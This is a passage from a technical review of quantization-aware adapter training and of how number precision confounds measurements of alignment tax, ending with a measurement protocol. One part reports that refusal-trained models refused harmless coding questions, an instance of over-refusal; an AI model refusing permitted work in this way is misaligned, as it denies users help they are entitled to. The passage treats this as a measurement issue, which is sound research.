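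This kind of training targets a specific quantizer. Switching between ordinary export tools, which all round to the nearest code, lowers accuracy by only about a point, but a different rounding rule can make accuracy collapse. When Li and colleagues took an adapter trained with nearest rounding and quantized the merged weights by rounding towards zero, accuracy on the Banking77 classification task fell from 91.6% to 0%. A 120B model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 9.1% on a similar task.

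Rounding towards zero is so harmful because it magnifies tiny updates. If a base weight has code 3 and the update lowers it to 2.999, nearest rounding returns 3, but rounding towards zero stores 2. In the Llama model, rounding towards zero changed 71% of the codes. Li and colleagues didn't find any serving software that applies this rule to 4-bit weights, so the result is a worst case. They also found that developers can guard against such changes by writing the 4-bit file once with the training quantizer. A server that reads those codes as they are then loads exactly the trained weights.

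Leaving out the rounding is just as risky. Li and colleagues report that a model scored 0% when they stored the unrounded sum W + sBA from such an adapter in 16 bits. Training never computed the loss with the unrounded weights, so it did nothing to keep them usable. A developer who wants a 16-bit file has to round the weights to the 4-bit format first, then save the rounded values in 16 bits. Running the adapter beside the base model would also apply the unrounded sum, so an adapter trained this way isn't a safe substitute for an ordinary one.

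### Matching the released format and the server

Sandha and colleagues used the same forward formula for two versions of NVIDIA's 120B Nemotron model, one in bfloat16 and one that mixes FP8, NVFP4 and bfloat16. They kept every scale NVIDIA shipped, so the merge changes only the stored values of the adapted weights. Because the base weights are already values that the storage format can represent, training starts from exactly the released model. After export, they recalculated all 5.09 billion adapted weights of the bfloat16 version from the base and the adapter and found no mismatches.

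The training library and the serving engine may compute different outputs from identical weights. Sandha and colleagues compared the two on the base model and copied the engine's behaviour into training wherever the two differed. For the bfloat16 version, they had to copy the FP8 rounding in the attention layers, described earlier, and remove the training library's lower limit on one internal quantity of the Mamba layers. On a smaller model trained with that limit in place, most of the gradient went into compensating for it.

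Such details matter because the adapter improved the log-probability of the desired actions by only a few ten-thousandths per token, and a single mismatched operation could shift that log-probability by more. However, the adapter fits only one serving setup. If a new engine computes differently, the developer has to repeat the comparison and may have to retrain.

Training through the rounding doesn't make a tiny update larger. The team's first run on the mixed-precision version used one learning rate for every format. The loss stayed at its starting value while the adapter kept growing, and no 4-bit code had changed when they stopped the run at step 105. They then multiplied the FP8 learning rate by four, because they had found, by enlarging an earlier adapter by various factors, that FP8 weights needed updates about four times larger to move as far as bfloat16 weights. The 4-bit weights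 would have needed a far larger increase, so instead of them the team trained other matrices in the same layers that NVIDIA stores in bfloat16.

Li and colleagues did change 4-bit codes, about 7% to 8% of the code bytes for each task. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, more than 80 times the rate Sandha and colleagues used. The 4-bit format can therefore hold a trained update if the update is large enough.

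The recipe also limits what the adapter learns. The loss rewards only the tokens in which the model acts, such as a command or the end of its turn. For the reasoning before each action, it adds a penalty of

100 × (e^R − R − 1)

where R is the average log-probability of the reasoning tokens under the base model minus that under the trained model. The penalty is zero when the averages agree and positive otherwise. In practice it made up less than 0.5% of the loss. The model's reasoning probably stayed the same mainly because the update was small and the loss never rewarded particular reasoning tokens.

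The mixed-precision version improved by 0.7 to 3.0 points on five coding benchmarks, and the training took 5.1 hours on four B300 GPUs. The bfloat16 version had a much larger gain on Terminal-Bench, but that figure may be somewhat inflated because the team scored four checkpoints on 67 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and released the best one. They chose the mixed-precision checkpoint before any evaluation, based on how far its weights had moved, so this kind of selection didn't inflate its gains.

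Developers no longer have to write such training code themselves. According to Sandha and colleagues, the open-source trainer Axolotl added a version of it for NVFP4 in July 2026 and one for reinforcement learning in bfloat16 in October 2026.

### LoTA-QAF: moving codes by one step

QA-LoRA's condition for an exact merge also allows updates that differ by whole rounding steps, and *LoTA-QAF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such updates. The base is again an integer model with codes and offsets, but the entries of A and B can only be −1, 0 or 1, so their product is a matrix of whole numbers between −r and r, where r is the rank.

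With r = 64, the merge typically works as follows:

1. If an entry of the product is above 48, raise the code of that weight by one. If it is below −48, lower the code by one. Otherwise leave the code alone.
2. Subtract 48 from the entries that raised a code and add 48 to those that lowered one. Average what remains over the group and divide by 64.
3. Shift the group's offset by that fraction of a rounding step.

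For example, an entry of 50 raises a code and leaves a remainder of 2, while an entry of 30 leaves the code unchanged and has a remainder of 30. If the remainders in a group average 3.2, the offset rises by 0.05 steps. Training uses the same codes and offsets, so the merge needs no further rounding. The software also has to check for codes already at the end of the range, since a 4-bit code of 15 can't go up. This check matters most at 2 bits, where two of the four codes are at the ends of the range.

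An ordinary optimizer can't train such an adapter, because it makes small adjustments and an entry can only change by a whole unit. LoTA-QAF instead picks the entries with the largest gradients at each step and moves each by one unit in the direction that lowers the loss. It starts with the top 5% of entries and ends with the top 0.01%.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on 4-bit Llama models. The LoRA column gives results for a 16-bit adapter that stays separate from the 4-bit base. The ViGGO dataset pairs structured data about video games with text.

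| Model and task | LoRA, unmerged | QA-LoRA | LoTA-QAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 70.20 | 68.69 | 70.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, database queries | 76.70 | 74.10 | 74.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ViGGO | 88.64 | 51.15 | 60.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 90.14 | 84.32 | 87.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, database queries | 82.90 | 77.65 | 78.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ViGGO | 89.72 | 85.35 | 86.46 |

LoTA-QAF did better than QA-LoRA on every task, which fits the argument that changing individual codes gives an adapter more freedom than shifting whole groups. Both fell far behind the ordinary adapter on ViGGO with the 8B model. An exact merge therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, because the restrictions that make the merge exact can prevent the adapter from learning the task. Chen and colleagues didn't merge the ordinary adapter, so it is unknown how much performance it would have lost in a merge.

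LoTA-QAF is also poorly suited to very small corrections. In the QA-LoRA example, moving a code by one step changes the weight by 0.0113, 28 times the update of 0.0004. The best threshold varied with the task and the number of bits, and training became harder at low precision. At 2 bits, the training loss on database queries settled at 0.375, compared with 0.132 for the ordinary adapter.

### Scale-QLoRA: training only the block scales

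Scale-QLoRA leaves every 4-bit code as it was released and trains only the scales. For a matrix of block scales S, it uses

S′ = round(S + sBA)

and multiplies the frozen codes by S′. The matrix A needs only one column per block instead of one per input. The rounding puts each scale on a value that the format can store, and a straight-through gradient again trains A and B. The merge writes the rounded scales into the file and copies the codes, so the merged weights are exactly the trained ones.

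In an NVFP4 block whose largest weight is 0.10, the scale is 0.10/6 = 0.0167, and a weight with code 2 has the value 0.0333. If training raises the scale by 10%, this weight becomes 0.0367, and the other 15 weights in the block also grow by 10%. Smaller changes are often impossible because NVFP4 stores scales in FP8, where neighbouring values are roughly 6% to 12% apart. In MXFP4, the next scale up is twice as large.

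The half-step rule applies to scales as well as weights, so training has to include the rounding. When Li and colleagues trained the scales in high precision and rounded them only at the merge, accuracy on Banking77 fell from 93.2% to 65.6%. In another test, they took an update already trained on the weights and calculated the scale changes that best approximated it. The resulting model scored 69.7% on a database task before rounding but 61.9% afterwards, slightly below the untrained model. The average change was about 0.4% of the scale, well below the half step of about 3%.

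Scale-QLoRA and training through the rounding of whole weights were about equally accurate. On Banking77, the merged 8B Llama model scored 93.7% with Scale-QLoRA and 93.0% with the other method. In a single comparison on the database task, rounding the whole weights scored two points higher, but over seven runs of each method, Scale-QLoRA averaged 69.9% and the other method 69.4%.

The clearer difference is speed. On the 8B model, a training step took 357 milliseconds with Scale-QLoRA, about a quarter of the 1,401 milliseconds with whole-weight rounding. On the 30B model, a Scale-QLoRA step took 3,958 milliseconds, slightly less than ordinary adapter training. Scale-QLoRA used less memory than whole-weight rounding on the 8B model (49 GB against 58 GB) but more on the 30B model (74 GB against 66 GB).

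Frozen codes also protect the merged model if a different quantizer is applied to it later. When Li and colleagues applied rounding towards zero to a 120B model merged with Scale-QLoRA, no weight changed. But they tested this only in MXFP4, and converting the file to a different 4-bit format rounds every weight again. An adapter trained for NVFP4's scales lost 13 points on Banking77 when they merged it using MXFP4's coarser scales.

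Changing the scale can't alter the proportions between weights in the same block or change the value of a weight whose code is zero. About 7% of the weights in the NVFP4 Llama model have that code.

Training the scales is less stable than training weights because an error in one scale affects the whole block. In early tests on the 8B model, a learning rate of 0.0002 gave 92.4% on Banking77 but only 18.6% on CLINC150, a similar classification task. Stopping when the validation score got worse prevented the collapse, but on CLINC150 this meant keeping the untrained model, which scored 76.0%. On the 30B model, many scales were already at the largest value that FP8 can store. Without a limit on their growth, the calculation broke down at step 18 and the merged model scored 0%. Results still varied between runs in the final experiments. On the database task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 70.2% in one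 run and 51.8% in a repeat, mostly because the model from the repeat wrote queries that didn't run.

### Keeping the adapter separate

An adapter kept separate from the 4-bit file needs no special training method, but it slows the model down by an amount that depends heavily on the serving software. Li and colleagues measured a 24% delay in generating text on vLLM, a common serving engine, with few requests at a time, and a 5.6% delay in processing prompts with large batches. Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference with other software. Their merged 8B model generated text 1.9 times as fast as the one with a separate adapter at 4 bits, 1.7 times as fast at 3 bits, and 2.0 times as fast at 2 bits. Developers should measure the delay on their own system before they accept the risks of a merge to avoid it.

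Storage is rarely a reason to merge. The 4-bit Llama model took 5.61 GiB alone and 5.77 GiB with a separate adapter, while a 16-bit merge took 14.96 GiB. Many adapters can also share one base, so keeping them separate is the most compact way to serve several versions of a model.

Serving software can also skip part of a separate adapter without raising an error, which could weaken the trained refusals. Running a short set of harmful prompts each time the server starts could reveal this.

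### Preference and safety training

The main experiments on these methods don't include preference training or refusal tests. Xu and colleagues used QA-LoRA to train models on general instructions, then tested their knowledge. The LoTA-QAF experiments cover knowledge, mathematics, database queries and ViGGO, and the Scale-QLoRA experiments cover classification, database queries, code and proofs. Sandha and colleagues trained on coding sessions and name safety patches as a possible use of their recipe, but they didn't test one.

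In the related experiments described earlier, training with simulated rounding preserved NVIDIA's reduction in over-refusal. It also kept unlearned knowledge from returning in Khan and Sohel's model, but that model lost most of what it was supposed to keep.

DPO could use rounded weights without any change to its form. With ℓ again standing for the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, the loss on a 4-bit base would be

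−log σ( β [ℓ(Q(Ŵ + D)) − ℓ(Ŵ)] )

Both terms now describe models that exist as 4-bit files, so the margins in the training log would apply to the model users receive. This would remove the mismatch from training on Ŵ but merging into W.

But small updates could stall training. As long as D is too small to change any code, Q(Ŵ + D) equals Ŵ and the loss stays at log 2 for every pair of replies. Sandha and colleagues saw a similar stall with their supervised loss. Someone who sees a flat loss might blame the preference data, so the software should log how many codes have changed.

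Using the original weights inside the quantizer, as L4Q does, should avoid the standstill, because those weights are not on the quantization grid and even a small update changes some codes. The reference model would be Q(W), the same 4-bit base as before if the quantizer and its settings are the same. However, the developer would need enough memory for the 16-bit weights during training.

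## Numerical precision as a confounder in measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax is a model's benchmark score before alignment training minus its score afterwards. It isolates the effect of training only if the base weights are in the same number format for both scores. QLoRA makes it easy to mix formats, because the first score often comes from the original 16-bit weights, while the trained model runs on a 4-bit base. The difference then also includes the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits.

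### An invented example

Suppose a base model and its aligned version get the following scores. All four are fictitious.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | Loss from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.0 | 68.5 | 1.5 |
| Aligned model | 69.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Alignment tax | 1.0 | 0.7 | |

A developer who compares the 16-bit base with the 4-bit aligned model measures a tax of 70.0 − 67.8 = 2.2 points, at least twice the tax at either precision. The opposite mistake, comparing the 4-bit base with the 16-bit aligned model, gives a tax of −0.5 points, as if alignment had made the model more capable.

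The 2.2 points are the total loss between the original model and the one that users receive. Better alignment data could recover less than half of that loss, because the rest comes from rounding.

Let S(m, p) be the score of model m at p bits. The tax at that precision is

T(p) = S(base, p) − S(aligned, p)

and the mixed comparison is T(16) plus the aligned model's rounding loss, or 1.0 + 1.2. As with refusal, a two-by-two design separates the effects, and the interaction term is

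T(4) − T(16) = 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3

If alignment and precision do not interact, the alignment tax is the same at both precisions. Otherwise, the tax depends on the precision, and the developer should report it for the precision that users will get.

Small interactions take many questions to measure. If 10% of the answers differ between two models, detecting a tax of 1 point takes about 7,800 questions, by the sample-size formula of Zhuang, Li and Fan. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 points would take more than 170,000, if the changes at the two precisions are independent. The design is therefore most useful for ruling out large interactions, like the 39-point one that NVIDIA's results imply for over-refusal.

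A QLoRA model and its baseline need to have the same quantization error in their weights. The number of bits in the file does not reliably show whether they do, because a 16-bit file can contain the dequantized 4-bit weights, Ŵ.

| Model to score | Matching baseline |
|---|---|
| 4-bit base with a separate adapter | The same 4-bit base with the adapter switched off |
| Ŵ + D in 16 bits | Ŵ in 16 bits |
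| W + D in 16 bits | W |
| Either merge, requantized | The base used in the merge, quantized in the same way |

### How much of a loss can come from rounding

Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, provide an extreme case. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to recognize handwritten digits from rows of numbers, and then tested how much of its earlier ability it had lost. Before training, they scored the model at both precisions:

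| Test | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K | 43.7 | 19.9 |

After QLoRA training at rank 16, the model scored 14.2 on GSM8K, 29.5 points below its full-precision score. Quantization to 4 bits had already caused 23.8 points of that loss before training began. Retault and Berreby measured from the 4-bit baseline, which gives a loss of 5.7 points. The other two tests would not have revealed the problem, so a developer can't assume that the effect of precision on one benchmark holds for another.

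Retault and Berreby's comparison between methods is less reliable. A sparse adapter, which changes only selected weights, forgot less than QLoRA, but they trained it on the full-precision base. Measuring each method against its own baseline removes the rounding loss, but further training may still more easily disturb a model that has already lost half its mathematical ability. The two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of epochs. They recommend a comparison with LoRA on an unquantized model.

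*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model's accuracy on 100 general questions fell from 84% to 67% after QLoRA training. As a control, the untrained model was quantized to 8 bits and scored 87%, and the paper concludes that quantization alone does not explain the drop. After training, the model got 21 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 4 right that it had previously missed. If training had no overall effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 experiments.

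Smaller losses are harder to interpret. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), QLoRA training on a specialized programming language lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 76.5% to 73.9%. With 9,183 questions, the drop is larger than sampling noise. But it measures forgetting only if both scores were taken at the same precision, because Fang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding alone took 3.8 points off the MMLU score of a Qwen3-8B model that had undergone unlearning. The FORM paper's losses on GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, amount to three problems out of 200 and one out of 164.

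### Adapters that repair the base

The measured alignment tax can be misleading even when precision is matched, because an adapter trained on a 4-bit base may recover some of the ability that rounding removed. Chen and colleagues, who developed LoTA-QAF, train some adapters for this purpose, with 300 steps on general instructions. Training on alignment data may have the same effect by accident.

Suppose the 4-bit base scores 68.5, as before. Alignment lowers the score by 1.0, but the adapter also repairs 1.2 points of rounding damage. The aligned model then scores 68.7, and the tax appears to be −0.2. If the developer later merges the adapter into the original weights, which have no rounding damage to repair, the 1.0-point loss may reappear.

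A second, control adapter can separate the two effects. The developer trains it on the same 4-bit base, with the same rank and number of steps, but on data with no alignment content. The original 16-bit model's answers to ordinary questions would be suitable, since training on them adds little that the model lacked before rounding. In this example the control would score 69.7, and subtracting the aligned model's 68.7 gives the true alignment tax of 1.0. This assumes that training on either dataset repairs the same amount of rounding damage, which is approximately true at best.

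A negative tax can be a real gain rather than an artefact. For example, instruction training can help a model follow a benchmark's answer format, which would also raise its score at 16 bits.

### Missing updates and mismatched adapters

A merged model can also appear to have a low alignment tax because rounding erased its training. Rounding had this effect in Li and colleagues' naive NVFP4 merges, and a test of general knowledge would probably have shown little forgetting in those models because little of the update remained. A tax measurement is therefore meaningful only alongside a measurement of the trained behaviour in the same model file.

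Some public adapters contain almost no update to begin with. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, studied what happens when developers add several downloaded adapters to one model. The study included an adapter only if its configuration named the model under test as its base model and the size of its total update, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of D, exceeded 1.

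Two adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed. One had a total update of only 0.02. The other had an update of 46, but its developer had trained it on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. The table shows how these adapters affected GSM8K accuracy.

| Adapters added to the model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| Four that passed both checks | 61.5 |
| The four, plus the near-zero adapter | 61.2 |
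| The four, plus the adapter for the wrong base | 38.1 |
| Two of the four, plus both defective adapters | 49.1 |

With both defective adapters in the set of four, the measured loss was about 22 points instead of 9. The abstract rounds the inflation to about 10 points and attributes it to both kinds of defect, but the experiment shows that the mismatched base caused nearly all of it. The near-zero adapter had almost no effect, so a study of forgetting would count it as an adapter that causes no forgetting.

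A quick behavioural test on ten short prompts did not reveal that one adapter was mismatched with its base model, because the adapter changed next-token probabilities by an amount within the range of the sound adapters. Comparing the names of the base models was enough to find the mismatch.

Aharon and colleagues also sampled 80 public adapters for two model families, and only six passed. Some of the other 74 did not load, but many would work on the base model they name. The failure rate therefore measures how often someone who picks adapters from search results would get one that doesn't fit, not how many adapters are defective.

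The experiments used unquantized bfloat16 models, so they don't measure the effect of 4-bit rounding. Applying a QLoRA adapter to the original weights is a much milder case of a mismatched base. Comparing model names would not detect it, because developers usually quantize the original model as they load it, so the adapter's configuration lists the same model name whether or not the base was quantized during training.

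An adapter could also pass the size check and still lose much of its update in a 16-bit merge. In this Llama model, the matrices that adapters can modify hold about 7 billion weights. A total update of 1 spread evenly over them is 0.000012 per weight, but a weight of 0.012 needs an update of about 0.00003 to change in bfloat16. Update size is also a poor predictor of harm. The smallest of the four sound adapters, with an update of 1.07, lowered GSM8K by 5.3 points on its own, and the largest, at 16.6, lowered it by 4.7.

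### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Many developers expect LoRA to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is an influential source for this view. Its listed settings include bfloat16 mixed precision, so a 4-bit base does not explain its result. The size of the effect depended on training length. On conversational data, full fine-tuning had forgotten the most after six epochs, but after two epochs it was the best model on both learning and forgetting.

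The comparison also depends on the learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each at a range of learning rates. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They could reproduce the 2024 result by comparing the methods only at the rate where each learned best. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

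Other comparisons also show no general advantage for LoRA. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5B model on new facts and counted the questions it could no longer answer, and *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) measured accuracy outside the medical training topic.

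| Measure of forgetting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Known MMLU answers lost (*Collaborative Parameter Learning*) | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Known MedQA answers lost (*Collaborative Parameter Learning*) | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Change in accuracy, smaller training set (*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*) | −1.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Change in accuracy, larger training set (*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*) | −4.7 points | −7.7 points |

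For alignment itself, the evidence is more favourable to LoRA. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* trained three reasoning models on refusals. Full fine-tuning made them safe but worse at reasoning, while rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning. The advantage did not carry over to an instruction-tuned model, which is a more common starting point for QLoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the full fine-tuning rate listed in the 2024 study. Given the results of Liu and colleagues, a lower rate might have reduced the alignment tax of full fine-tuning. The training appendix does not state the number format used for either method.

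That study also shows how refusals can be mistaken for lost ability. The coding benchmark's software originally started each of the model's answers with a sentence introducing a Python script. This hid part of the fully fine-tuned models' alignment tax, because it made them write code when they would often have refused. It also made the reasoning models skip their usual reasoning. The researchers removed the sentence. But refusing a coding question is over-refusal, which different training data might fix, rather than evidence that the model has forgotten how to program.

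Precision can confound these comparisons in two ways. First, comparing full fine-tuning of a 16-bit model with QLoRA changes both the training method and the precision of the base model. Second, the trained weights themselves may differ in precision. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), LoRA keeps its adapter in 32 bits by default, while full fine-tuning may update bfloat16 weights directly. Small updates can then be lost to rounding in full fine-tuning but not in LoRA, so full fine-tuning may learn less and forget less for reasons unrelated to rank. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, 32-bit and direct bfloat16 updates reached similar peak rewards when each used its own best learning rate.

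A sound comparison needs full fine-tuning and LoRA runs on the 16-bit model and QLoRA runs on the 4-bit model, all with the same data. Comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA shows the effect of the method, and comparing LoRA with QLoRA shows the effect of quantizing the base model. A literature search found no study of forgetting or alignment tax that includes all three and scores each against a matching baseline. *AQLoRA* (2026) compares LoRA with QLoRA on the 1.3B model phi-1.5, where average accuracy was 74.80 for 16-bit LoRA and 74.69 for QLoRA. These scores suggest that QLoRA learned about as well as LoRA, but they don't measure what the models forgot.

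### Noise from arithmetic and software

Even with identical weights, a model's score can change with the hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a rounding step at 1.0, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves it at 1.0.

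The number of graphics cards and the batch size change this order. As with 8-bit rounding, the tiny difference can change an early token and therefore the rest of the answer. The researchers ran each model on twelve combinations of card type, card count and batch size, with the model always choosing the most probable token. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve, in percentage points.

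| Model and mathematics test | bfloat16 | float16 | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME has only 30 problems, which explains part of its large spread. On MATH500, the noise in bfloat16 is about as large as the 1-point tax in the invented example. Running both models on the same hardware does not cancel the noise, because rounding changes different answers in each model.

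Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs with random sampling, or calculating in 32 bits when there is only one run. Their software stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. This would make a QLoRA comparison more repeatable, but it would not remove the quantization error in the base model.

The choice of serving engine can matter even more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in float16 on six engines with the same prompts and settings. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with Hugging Face's transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models locally. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% and 74.3% respectively. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

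The largest gaps came from default settings. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalized repeated words, which hurts step-by-step mathematics. Correcting each setting separately raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 and 11.7 points. QLoRA developers are particularly at risk because they may score the 16-bit base in the training library and the finished 4-bit model in a local program. The change of engine alone could add ten points to the apparent tax for Llama 3.1 8B.

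After Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, smaller differences remained, with no consistent direction. Readers often can't check for such effects. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine they used.

Benchmark scores also vary with the evaluation software and the prompt. When Aharon and colleagues retested the same merged model, its GSM8K score rose from 60.3% to 61.5%, which they attribute to updates in the evaluation library. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. The unmodified Llama model scored 70.7% in the standard test and 81.4% when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, although the second test used only 500 of the questions. Adding the four sound adapters lowered the score by 13.8 points in the second test, compared with about 10 in the standard test.

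Published scores are therefore risky baselines. Retault and Berreby measured 51.7 on HellaSwag for a model whose developers reported 66.1. Using the reported score would have added about 14 points to any drop in score they measured. The two base scores for Nemotron on Terminal-Bench differ for a similar reason.

Results also vary between training runs. In one comparison, *AQLoRA*'s method beat QLoRA by 1.1 points with a single random seed, but by only 0.3 points on average across three seeds.

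### A protocol for measuring the tax

Kaya's tests of quantized chat models include most of what a good protocol needs, but they lack a capability benchmark. Instead, they score models on how well they predict the 16-bit model's own replies, which favours the 16-bit model. Measuring the alignment tax therefore requires tasks whose correct answers don't come from that model.

1. **Match the precision.** Score the model that users will receive against the baseline with the same quantization error. To find out how much rounding contributes, score the base and the aligned model at both precisions.
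2. **Use one engine.** Keep the version, prompt template, decoding settings, hardware and batch size the same, and rerun the baseline instead of copying a published score. If the two number formats need different engines, first run the 16-bit model in both. Kaya did this and found differences of 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither of them significant.
3. **Pair the questions.** Give both models the same questions, save every answer and apply McNemar's test to the ones that changed. If 10% of answers change, GSM8K's 1,319 questions can reliably reveal only a tax of about 2.4 points or more.
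4. **Add an 8-bit control.** Score 8-bit copies of both models on the same questions. A 4-bit effect no larger than the 8-bit one is weak evidence of damage.
5. **Measure refusal and over-refusal alongside capability.** Count refused benchmark questions separately from wrong answers. A low tax means little if the model no longer declines harmful requests, and a high one may come from refusals of harmless questions.
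6. **Repeat the training.** Use several random seeds, and on a 4-bit base add an adapter trained on neutral data to estimate how much rounding damage training repairs.
7. **Check the stored weights.** Confirm that the adapter belongs to the base, including its quantization settings. After merging, subtract the matching base weights from the stored weights and compare the result with D in both size and direction. For a 4-bit file, also count the codes that changed. If almost nothing changed, the benchmark has measured the base model twice.
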